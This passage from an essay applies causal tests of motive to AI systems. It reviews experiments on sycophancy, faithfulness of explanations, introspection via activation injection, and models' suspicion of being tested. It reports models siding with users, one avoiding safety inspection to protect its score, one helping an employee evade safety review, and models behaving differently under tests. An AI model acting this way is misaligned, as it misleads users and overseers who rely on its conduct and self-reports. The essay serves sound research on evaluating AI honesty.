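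Age discrimination falls under a different statute, and in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) the U.S. Supreme Court's majority held that an employee must prove that the employer would not have acted as it did but for the employee's age. The burden of proof never shifts to the employer. In 2013 the Court extended the but-for test to retaliation claims. *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law* objects that this test is often inadequate when there are two possible motives. The test is weak in overdetermined cases, because an employer who would have dismissed someone out of prejudice alone escapes liability if the person's lateness alone would also have been enough.

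*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) showed that the but-for test can also favour employees. The Supreme Court held that an employer who dismisses a man for being attracted to men discriminates because of sex, since it would have kept a woman who was attracted to men. This holds even if the employer was thinking about sexual orientation and not about sex. The majority reasoned that an event can have several but-for causes, so sex need not be the only or main cause.

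### Deciding without knowing

In most civil cases, judges and juries need only find a claim more likely true than not. Suppose a judge is 60% sure in each of a hundred cases that the employer would have made the same decision anyway, and that this confidence is well founded. The judge should find for the employer every time, and about forty of those findings will be false, even if the judge makes no mistake about the evidence or the law.

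When the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses, and the verdict doesn't establish what the employer would have done. A teacher in Doyle's position wins, because the school board has failed to show that it would have made the same decision. An older worker suing under *Gross* loses, because the worker has failed to show that the employer would have decided differently.

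An appeal adds limited certainty about a person's motive. The Sixth Circuit asked only whether the trial judge's finding about Doyle was clearly erroneous, and the Supreme Court asked only whether Witmer's board had some basis for doubting him. Another judge or board could have reached the opposite finding in either case, and that finding might also have been upheld.

The same caution applies to the men whom the British tribunals refused. In March 1940 a member of Parliament asked the minister why so many genuine objectors were failing to get exemption, and the minister answered that he was not the judge. The member assumed the men were genuine, which the tribunals had not accepted. But a refusal shows only that a man did not convince the panel, and a sincere man who was nervous or bad at arguing might well have been refused.

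## AI systems whose counterfactual choices can be run

An experimenter can give a language model the same choice again with one consideration removed, which nobody could do for the man who enlisted. The model's answer depends on the text it receives, on parameters that stay fixed unless someone retrains it, and on chance. If the experimenter deletes a sentence from the prompt and submits the rest in a new conversation, the model has no record of its earlier answer, so that answer cannot influence the new one, whereas a person who chooses twice may try to be consistent.

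A model normally picks each word at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper on models' explanations of their own answers, argues that a single run is not definitive evidence of whether an explanation is faithful. Researchers can instead run each version of a prompt many times and compare how often a behaviour occurs. The result is a rate, such as refusal in 60% of runs, instead of a claim that the model would have refused. More runs make the rate more precise. With 30 runs of each version, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13, so a fall from 50% to 40% could easily be due to chance.

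Take the earlier example of a model that cites harm to a third party when it refuses a request, though its prompt also contains a sign of a test. Four versions of the prompt might produce these invented rates:

| Prompt mentions the harm | Prompt contains the sign of a test | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 20% |
| No | No | 5% |

Removing the harm reduces refusals from 90% of runs to 20%, so at least 70 of every 90 refusals depended on it. If the sign of a test is removed instead, the model still refuses in 60% of runs. Between 50 and 60 of every 90 original refusals would therefore have happened without that sign, though we cannot tell which ones. So the harm was usually necessary for the refusal, and more often than not it was enough without the sign of a test.

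Broad's test of sufficiency requires removing everything else that favours refusal. Even the second row may not do this, because the 5% in the last row must come from something else. Most of the experiments below change one thing at a time, so they mainly test necessity.

### Asking a model what it would have decided

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can work out such counterfactuals without running them. They used 65 scenarios, each asking a model a yes-or-no question about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with "yes" always favouring the person. They wrote each scenario once for every combination of two genders and four races, making 520 prompts, and once more without mentioning race or gender. The model's answer to this last version is the blinded answer,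 which is what it actually decides when it does not know the person's race or gender.

They measured answers in logits, here the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". At 0 the two answers are equally likely, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. If the blinded answer is 0, an answer 1.34 logits higher means a 79% chance of "yes", and one 3.85 logits higher means a 98% chance. (GPT-4.1's probabilities varied between identical calls even at the least random setting, so Christian and Mazor averaged 50 calls.)

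The table gives the average distance between each model's answer and its blinded answer, in logits.

| Instruction to the model | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as you would have without knowing them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a redacted version of the scenario | 7.25 | 3.81 |

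Every instruction moved the models further from their blinded answers, and the instruction closest to Broad's question moved them furthest. A distance of 9.24 logits multiplies or divides the odds by about 10,000. This may not change the answer, since a model that moves from 15 logits to 6 still outputs "yes" more than 99% of the time. But the distance shows that the models could not reproduce what they would have done, much as people with hindsight bias cannot set aside what they know.

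The instructions reduced the models' systematic preferences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people under the three simpler instructions. But the models' answers to particular cases became less like their blinded answers, partly because the instructions also changed how readily the models said "yes" to anyone. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by default, but favoured female applicants when asked what it would have decided without knowing their gender. A person who tries to allow for his vanity could overcorrect in the same way, and nobody could show him his blinded answer.

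To show each model what it would have decided without the redacted information, Christian and Mazor gave it the decision of a fresh copy of itself that had seen only the redacted scenario. Both models mostly deferred to the copy, and their final answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they were given any other instruction or none. When the models could choose whether to consult a copy, they did so in at most 35% of cases and sometimes left gendered pronouns in the text they sent. Deferring to the copy improves the decision but doesn't show self-knowledge, because the model is reading an experimental result that an observer could also read.

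GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are older models, and newer ones may predict their own answers better. Christian and Mazor expect the difficulty to last, because a more capable model also has a more capable model to simulate. However, a model could predict its answers without fully simulating itself. If it had learnt only that it tends to favour one group, it could correct for that.

### Siding with the user

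The same researchers wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about washing up, and gave the models both parties' accounts in full. They changed only which account the user claimed as "my side" and the order in which the two appeared. Support for a position was higher when it was the user's rather than the other party's, by an average of 16.10 logits for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. When they told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and on average sided against the user.

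Christian and Mazor then showed each model the verdict that a copy of it had reached when the parties were identified only by letters. GPT-4.1 followed this verdict in 79% of cases overall, 83% when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report 85% overall, but 94% and 89% for the two kinds of verdict. These figures cannot all describe the same cases, since an overall rate must lie between the rates for its two parts. Christian and Mazor do not explain the discrepancy, so the Qwen rates may be unreliable.

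Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic". The selective deferral suggests that the user's identity still affected the answer when the model could see the blinded verdict. But someone who rejects an independent verdict mainly when it goes against a friend may sincerely believe that the verdict was mistaken. Calling the bias knowing would also require evidence that the model represented the user's identity as its reason.

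### Reasons cited and considerations that changed the choice

An explanation can be unfaithful because it omits something that influenced the behaviour or cites something that did not. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) looked for both faults in four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model played a professional about to launch an AI system, such as one that helps with emergency triage. It could inspect evidence about the system's safety first or launch without doing so. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and a cancelled project earned nothing. The prompt gave the cost of inspecting, the probability of finding a problem and how serious past problems had been. The model then chose and explained its choice in a few sentences.

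Another AI system classified nearly all of these reasons as comparisons of expected costs and expected benefits, though Tafveez concedes that the classification rules favoured this category. Tafveez then changed one feature of the prompt in cases where a model had skipped the inspection, and recorded how often the model now inspected.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
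|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a problem raised to 70% | 19% | 9% | 66% | 30% |
| Obligation to fix problems removed | 0% | 64% | No cases | 8% |

Making the inspection free had a far larger effect, changing 91% to 100% of each model's decisions, and making the possible problem more serious changed 79% to 100%. Raising the probability changed only 30% of Sonnet 4.6's decisions, yet at least 92% of its new explanations mentioned the higher probability. The models' explanations also nearly always mentioned the changes in cost and severity, which affected their decisions most.

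The systems' explanations were less reliable about how information was presented. When Tafveez replaced vague background records with a named report, 48% to 80% of the selected decisions changed, but only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned the report. Similarly, in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, the position of the stockings influenced shoppers who did not think of it as a reason for their choice.

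In some prompts, a model that found a problem had to fix it before launch, which gave it a motive not to look. This duty tests whether models behave like the dictators who chose not to learn whether they were hurting someone. Removing it never changed GPT-5.5's choice in 23 cases, but changed o3's choice in 64% of 25 cases. A separate experiment suggests that o3 was mainly protecting its points. When inspection was free, o3 inspected in every run without a duty to fix what it found and in 86% of runs with one. The rate fell to 40% when the prompt added that the repairs might delay or cancel the project.

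A model can cite probability faithfully and still make the same choice when the probability changes. If a problem would certainly cause a failure, finding it saves 150 points, so inspection is worth 15 points when the probability of a problem is 10% and 105 when it is 70%. A model that weighs expected costs and benefits should therefore refuse a 60-point inspection fee at 10% and accept it at 70%. But if the worst likely finding is a mislabelled setting, inspection is worth almost nothing at either probability. Tafveez does not report flip rates separately for serious and trivial problems, so some of the unchanged decisions may have been reasonable.

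The changes also test different counterfactuals. Making inspection free removes a motive for skipping it, as Broad's test of necessity requires. Making the problem worse strengthens the motives against skipping, which his test holds fixed. If a model changes its decision in the second case, this shows how much opposition its reasons for skipping could overcome, but not that any of them was necessary. Tafveez also selected cases in which each change could plausibly matter, so the rates show that a consideration can be decisive, but not how often it is in general.

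### Supplying what a rejected candidate lacked

Some explanations suggest their own counterfactual test. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked models a factual question with several possible answers, each with a short profile, and then asked which one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. In one case, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length did not change its choice. (The added date was false, but the model's complaint was only that the profile gave none.)

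The results are mixed. With three models and four options, only the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate in 25 cases, and only the irrelevant sentence did in 7. In the rest of the roughly 380 comparisons, the two sentences had the same result. After correcting for the number of tests, Rastogi found no statistically reliable difference of this kind with three other models, or with the original three models and six options. With six options, even the irrelevant sentence drew more choices to the candidate the model had named than to one it had not mentioned, by 36 cases to 9. Adding a sentence about a close rival may therefore change the choice, whatever the sentence says.

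About 32% of the models' specific complaints about missing facts were false, because the profile already contained the fact. These errors are stronger evidence against those explanations than a failure to switch would be. A model might have two reasons to reject a candidate, each sufficient by itself, and mention only one. If Rastogi supplies the missing fact, the model still rejects the candidate for the other reason, even though the stated reason was genuine. A model that does switch is making a new decision with new evidence, so the test may not show why it made the first one. Rastogi accepts that nobody yet knows whether the stated reasons caused the original choices.

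### Whether explanations help to predict behaviour

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in related cases, instead of checking each cited reason. An accurate account of what mattered should help. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Harry Mayne and colleagues had other models predict a model's answers to altered questions, with and without its explanation. The explanations improved accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and those of the best models corrected about a third of the predictors' errors. Most errors remained, but the explanations evidently contain some information about how the model decides.

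*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), written a few months earlier by some of the same researchers, reached a more negative conclusion. In that experiment, as Rastogi describes it, the model edited the prompt itself, and the researchers looked at how large the edit was. Size matters because rewriting the whole prompt might change the answer without showing what it had depended on, while too small an edit might not change it at all. Mayne and colleagues called such self-written counterfactuals unreliable. The two results are compatible, since a model's explanation may indicate roughly which considerations matter without showing how much each must change to alter the answer. The people who chose between homes could be in the same position, because a small error about how much weight they gave each consideration could give the wrong result in a close case.

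Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to use training to make a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, more faithful. They inserted a cue into questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, and rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict what the first would answer without the cue. After training, there was a 35-point rise in a score that combined how often the second model detected an influence that was there with how often it correctly found none.

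The gain was only 2 points when the altered questions were ordinary variations with no planted cue, and the training did not carry over to cues against an answer. So a good result with one kind of planted cue may be weak evidence about explanations in general. The training also does not discourage a model from deferring to the professor, as long as its reasoning shows that it did. Similarly, a man who admits that he enlisted to please his friends explains his action faithfully, but the action may deserve no moral credit.

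Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted in *Would This Change Your Answer?* Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The original names had suggested a range that the code did not produce. In another case, a model helped an employee avoid safety review in secret, and the researchers traced this to a line in its instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold".

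The researchers automated the search with an AI agent that picked out unexpected responses, proposed causes and tested them with several prompt edits each. For the evaluation data, it ran every edited prompt 30 times. The researchers counted an edit as effective if it changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed the rate by at most 15. For their evaluation, they also removed edits that altered several things at once.

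The researchers then trained two models on tens of thousands of these results to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both models improved on new cases, including a kind not included in the training, in which a user gives an opinion about someone's moral dilemma and asks for a verdict. The researchers asked each model whether its verdict would change without the user's opinion, and in half the cases it would. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered "yes" and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B always answered "no", so each was right half the time. After training, Qwen3-8B was right about 87% of the time, but Qwen3.5-397B only about 56%.

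This improvement may not come from introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and, separately, on data about each other. When both models were trained on the same examples of one model's behaviour, the other model predicted that behaviour as well as the model itself did. They therefore found no evidence that the models had privileged access to facts about themselves, though they note that another team had found some with the same pair of models on a narrower task. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they often contained specific, confident claims that were false.

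### What an edit to a prompt removes

The experimenter knows exactly which words have changed, but changing them may introduce several considerations at once. Tafveez's most serious problem was a bias against a protected group, which introduced discrimination and legal liability as well as greater harm. The dataset that Christian and Mazor started from had a similar fault. Its prompts were supposed to differ only in the person's race, gender and age, but when Christian and Mazor removed the word for race and compared otherwise matching prompts, 1,729 of 1,890 sets still differed in wording. One version said that a Black recruit, "while young", had great potential, but the version for a white recruit omitted "while". They rewrote the scenarios from fixed templates, but still had to change "she" to "they" to remove gender, and a model might treat "they" as information about the person.

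Asking a model to justify its choice may also change what it chooses. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites studies in which models performed worse on a task when asked to explain their answers.

Even a clean edit removes information without necessarily removing a motive. If the enlisting man had believed that his friends would never find out, he would still have disliked being thought a coward, but this dislike would no longer have favoured enlisting, which may be enough for Broad's purposes. Likewise, deleting a sentence from a model's prompt may be enough if that sentence is the only thing that makes the model respond as though it were in a test.

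But the model may respond in that way to any unusual request, even one with no obvious sign of a test. Deleting the sign would then leave the rival influence in place, and the model might go on refusing for the same reason. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that concern for the third party was enough to cause the refusal. Training may also have given the model a general tendency to refuse or to please the user, which no particular sentence in the prompt produces. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits behaviour whose cause can be edited, and that an unspoken suspicion of being tested, for example, may have no clean counterfactual. When there is no sentence to delete, researchers have to look for evidence in the model's internal states.

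## Whether AI reports of motive draw on inner access

A model that declines a request may add, "I refused because it was wrong." People have written sentences like this so often that a model trained on their writing could produce one after any refusal, whatever caused it. For the sentence to be a report of a motive rather than a plausible guess, the wrongness of the request must have influenced the refusal. The explanation must also depend on that influence, so that the model would have given a different one if something else had made it refuse.

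In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) uses "grounding" to mean that a model's self-report causally depends on the internal state it describes. A model trained to say that it is a transformer, the usual design for language models, can be right without inspecting its own structure. It could similarly learn to say that it refuses harmful requests for moral reasons. That explanation could be true of most of its refusals even if the report didn't depend on what caused any of them.

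Even a grounded report may use only evidence that other people have, as when a model rereads its own answer and infers a motive from it. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition of introspection, which requires a report to draw on the model's internal activity but does not require privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that this definition is too easy to satisfy. In an experiment it describes, models judged whether they had written a sentence at a high or low temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. They did no better than chance or than another model judging the same sentence, and they seemed to rely on general knowledge of what high-temperature sentences look like.

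### Whether a model can predict itself better than another model can

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access by asking models about their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character would be or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Binder and colleagues trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, and trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

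Llama 3.1 70B then predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time on new tasks, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not bring it up to Llama's accuracy. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, though nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

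Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out its answer to the hypothetical prompt and then reads off the property it was asked about. This would be useful for Broad's test, which asks what an agent would have done in a different situation. But Binder and colleagues' models were given the whole hypothetical prompt. To say whether it would have refused had there been no sign of a test, a model has to ignore a sign that is still in its prompt, and the models that Christian and Mazor studied were bad at ignoring such information.

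The advantage also disappeared in the task most like acting under social pressure, which was to predict whether a model would change its answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise another difficulty. Llama might predict itself better than GPT-4o predicts it only because the two models differ in many ways. A fairer test would compare Llama with a nearly identical model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers used to start its training.

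Song and colleagues tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured which sentence each model found more probable, and also asked it which was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match a nearly identical model's. Song and colleagues found no such advantage, and neither did Karvonen and colleagues when they trained two models on each other's behaviour. These results don't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models predicted themselves poorly until they had special training. Song and colleagues used no such training, so both could be right if models can acquire some privileged access but do not normally have it.

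### Reporting how much each consideration counts

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report how much weight they give to each feature of a choice, a question that Morris and colleagues had studied in people choosing homes. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 invented agents, such as Macbeth buying a flat. They assigned each agent random weights for five features, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training examples showed the agents' choices but never their weights.

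The researchers used new choices to estimate the weights the models had learnt. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Versions without the training gave reports almost unrelated to these weights, so common sense cannot explain the result. After further training on correct reports for half of the agents, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The same training also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not taught, raising the correlation for GPT-4o from 0.46 to 0.71.

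Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line relation with GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in its weights before the extra training and about 55% afterwards. That is impressive, but the reports would often still be too imprecise to settle whether one consideration was sufficient in a close case.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training the models on choices may also have taught them to describe those choices correctly without introspecting. Similarly, someone brought up to return lost wallets may also learn to call himself honest, and be right, without ever examining his motives.

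Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside a model to see whether choosing and reporting use the same computation. They trained the open model Qwen3-32B on choices like Macbeth's and never on reports. The model learnt to follow the intended weights long before it could accurately report how it was choosing. Early in training, its choices correlated with those weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later these figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

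A language model processes text in a series of layers. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training from successive layers, they found evidence that the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier by the time the reports became accurate. They suggest the preferences then appeared early enough for the parts of the model that put things into words to use them.

They also built 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one gave accurate reports. They estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means the patterns match and 0 means they are unrelated, the similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but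 on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

This is the best evidence so far that a report of a preference can depend on the preference that produces the choice. But all the accurate models started from a late stage of Qwen's training and all the inaccurate ones from an early stage, so the measure may partly reflect other differences between those stages. The result is also not evidence of privileged access, since the researchers could estimate the weights from the models' choices.

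### Planting a thought and asking about it

Lindsey tested dependence more directly by changing a model's internal state while it answered. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations produced by a prompt in capital letters, subtracted the activations produced by a control prompt, and added the difference to Claude Opus 4.1's activations while it answered whether it noticed an injected thought. In one example, the model said it noticed one and connected it with loudness or shouting. The model reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred that a thought had been injected.

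Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected concepts in this way about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. Lindsey stresses that models usually fail, and that they may invent other details they report, such as the thought feeling "overly intense".

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on motive. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's answer where it did not belong, and Claude called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before that point, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude's report about the word therefore depended on an internal state, as a grounded report should. But the thought of bread had not produced the word, because Lindsey had written it. Similarly, the enlisting man may correctly remember thinking of his duty even though something else moved him to enlist.

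Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect injections at all. An injection makes a model's state unusual, so the model might be noticing only that something is odd. They therefore added trials that used the wording of the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without altering its activations. Four open models often mistook these trials for injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude, because only Anthropic has access to its activations. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue similarly that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the concept.

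Singh and colleagues also require a model to represent its own state *as* its own. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold would give accurate and grounded reports without representing itself. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives some evidence that models can do more. It identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where the model says it occurred, and concludes that the model processes information about its state before answering. But a report of motive requires more than this, because the model has to represent both a consideration and the part it played in the decision.

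Some apparent successes do not require access to internal states. In one earlier experiment, models had to predict how strongly they held a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, against a false claim in the prompt. Singh and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the initial numerical codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifier predicted two such measures for Gemma 3 27B with 57% and 50% accuracy, compared with 48% and 42% for the model itself. An explanation for a refusal may be just as easy to guess, since anyone who reads a harmful request can suggest harm as the reason.

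### States that affect behaviour but go unreported

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the computations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their answers scored 0.5007. But in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes, a classifier that read the activations detected the changes 95.8% and 75% of the time. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident in it when its state had been altered. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar result for an injected "pain" state, which changed a model's behaviour even though the model's rate of reporting it rarely exceeded the rate in matched control trials.

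How well a model can identify a change to its internal activations can depend heavily on where the change is made. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences in the open model OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which sentence they had altered. It was right 89.6% of the time when the change was at the first layer, but only 37.7% when a change of equal strength, relative to the model's normal activations, was six layers later. Guessing would give 11%. A simple classifier reached 99.1% on the first-layer changes, so the model may have succeeded there only because the change was easy to detect. Its success is therefore weak evidence that it could report a less obvious influence.

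Given these findings, if a model does not mention suspecting a test, that is only weak evidence that suspicion did not affect what it did.

### Training reports to depend on what they describe

An accurate report may rely on something that only correlates with the state it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, call this "causal bypass". They trained small models to report internal quantities, such as how active a particular unit was when the model read a certain word. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when they replaced the real value with another, the reports often did not change to match, especially for units in late layers. The models had evidently learnt to predict the value from other signals.

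A man who usually acts from duty could make the same kind of error. If he says after every good deed that duty moved him, he will usually be right, but he will say the same even when shame moved him.

Tang and colleagues reduced causal bypass by randomly changing the value during training and teaching the model to report the new value. The reports then followed the changes much better. They were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text when the value was left unchanged. The skill carried over to other positions in a text, but not to units or layers the model hadn't been trained to report on. Training on more units and layers worked when there was enough data.

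The method needs a value that the experimenter can set. Setting the activity of one unit is easy, but nobody knows which numbers inside a model to change so that it refuses out of concern for a third party rather than out of habit. Training on the wrong numbers might produce confident reports about something other than the motive.

### Ratings of a whistleblower's motives

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared the open model Gemma 4 12B's ratings of moral motives with how strongly its activations represented each motive. The model rated how far various motives explained the actions of a fictional physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services the colleague never provided. Wu and Shi used simple classifiers to read the activations at the same point in the model's processing.

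On both measures, 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright, and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposing motive. The table gives the results when the physician reports the fraud inside his clinic.

| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm the colleague | 0.10 | −0.02 |

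The model's ratings of the physician's duty and concern for others were clearly higher than the classifiers' readings of its activations. For self-interest and intent to harm, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the classifiers detected no suspicion of malice beyond what the model reported. Some of the gap in the duty ratings could arise because the model represents duty in ways that the classifiers miss.

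The study concerns another agent's motives, so it bears only indirectly on self-report. Carruthers thinks people explain their own behavior with the same ideas they use to explain other people's. If a model likewise explains its own refusals with the ideas it applies to characters in a story, it might overstate its own sense of duty too. Testing that would require the same comparison for a choice the model itself had made.

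### Claims of conscientious refusal

Anthropic's constitution asks a model to be a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines to help. A model can do this without knowing its motives, because it only has to be open about not helping. The phrase describes the behavior Anthropic wants and is not evidence of why the model behaves that way. A model that says it refused because the request was wrong goes further, and makes the kind of claim that a tribunal for conscientious objectors had to judge in 1940.

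The studies above give limited support to such a claim, because they show that some models can report trained preferences with fair accuracy and that these reports can come from some of the same computation as the choices. But the preferences were for things like flats, and nothing in the training favored a flattering answer. Developers may train a model both to refuse harmful requests and to describe its refusals as principled. The model could then learn to give that explanation routinely when it refuses.

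Experimenters could adapt the method of Plunkett and colleagues to test whether a model's reports of motive draw on inner access. They could train many versions of a model to decide whether to refuse requests by giving randomly chosen weights to harm to third parties, the user's likely displeasure and signs of a test, and then ask each version why it had refused. If a version that refused mainly because of signs of a test still said that the request was wrong, its explanation would not be a report of its motive. If the explanations varied with the weights, they would be at least partly accurate, and experimenters could then look for shared computation as Atkinson and colleagues did.

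### Good conduct when a model does not expect a test

Developers can also study a model's motives without asking about them. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested, much as the enlisting man's friends gave him a reason to enlist. To reduce this effect, developers can make the test look more like ordinary use. They can also find a pattern of activations that distinguishes prompts that look like tests from other prompts, and subtract it while the model works. This subtraction is the reverse of Lindsey's injection, and it can reduce suspicion that doesn't come from any particular sentence in the prompt.

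Suppose a model refuses to falsify a record in 96% of runs, and in 90% after an experimenter weakens the pattern thought to carry its suspicion of being tested (both figures are invented). At least 86 of every 96 original refusals would then have happened even with the pattern weakened. This would mean that the other influences on the model were usually sufficient, which is what Broad's test checks, but only if the pattern really carried the suspicion and the experimenter removed nearly all of it. The model's statement that it does not suspect a test is weak evidence that the suspicion is gone, because models often fail to report states that affect them.

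Changing activations can also have side effects. When Wu and Shi tried to lower Gemma's ratings of duty this way, those ratings moved only after the change was strong enough to make the ratings of other motives overshoot. Experimenters should therefore compare the result with the effect of a random change that disrupts the model about as much, as Ferrara did with one model. Otherwise a fall in good conduct might show only that the model was working less well.

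A model's suspicion that it is being tested can encourage bad conduct. The model might falsify a record because it thinks the situation is unreal and nobody will be hurt. Weakening the suspicion would then improve its behaviour by removing an excuse rather than a rival motive.

If the model still refuses when it doesn't suspect a test, the refusal may come from a judgement that falsifying records is wrong. It may also come from a trained habit, a tendency to avoid unusual requests or a prediction that the user would object. This result rules out only the explanation that the model refused because it suspected a test. It also doesn't show that the model has a conscience in Broad's sense, which requires a desire to do what is right as such and a capacity for remorse, because a model with neither could still refuse.

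To learn whether a moral consideration was necessary, the experimenter would have to leave the suspicion unchanged and weaken the model's representation of the wrong. If the model still refused just as often, the refusals would not have depended on that representation, even if the model kept saying that falsifying the record was wrong.
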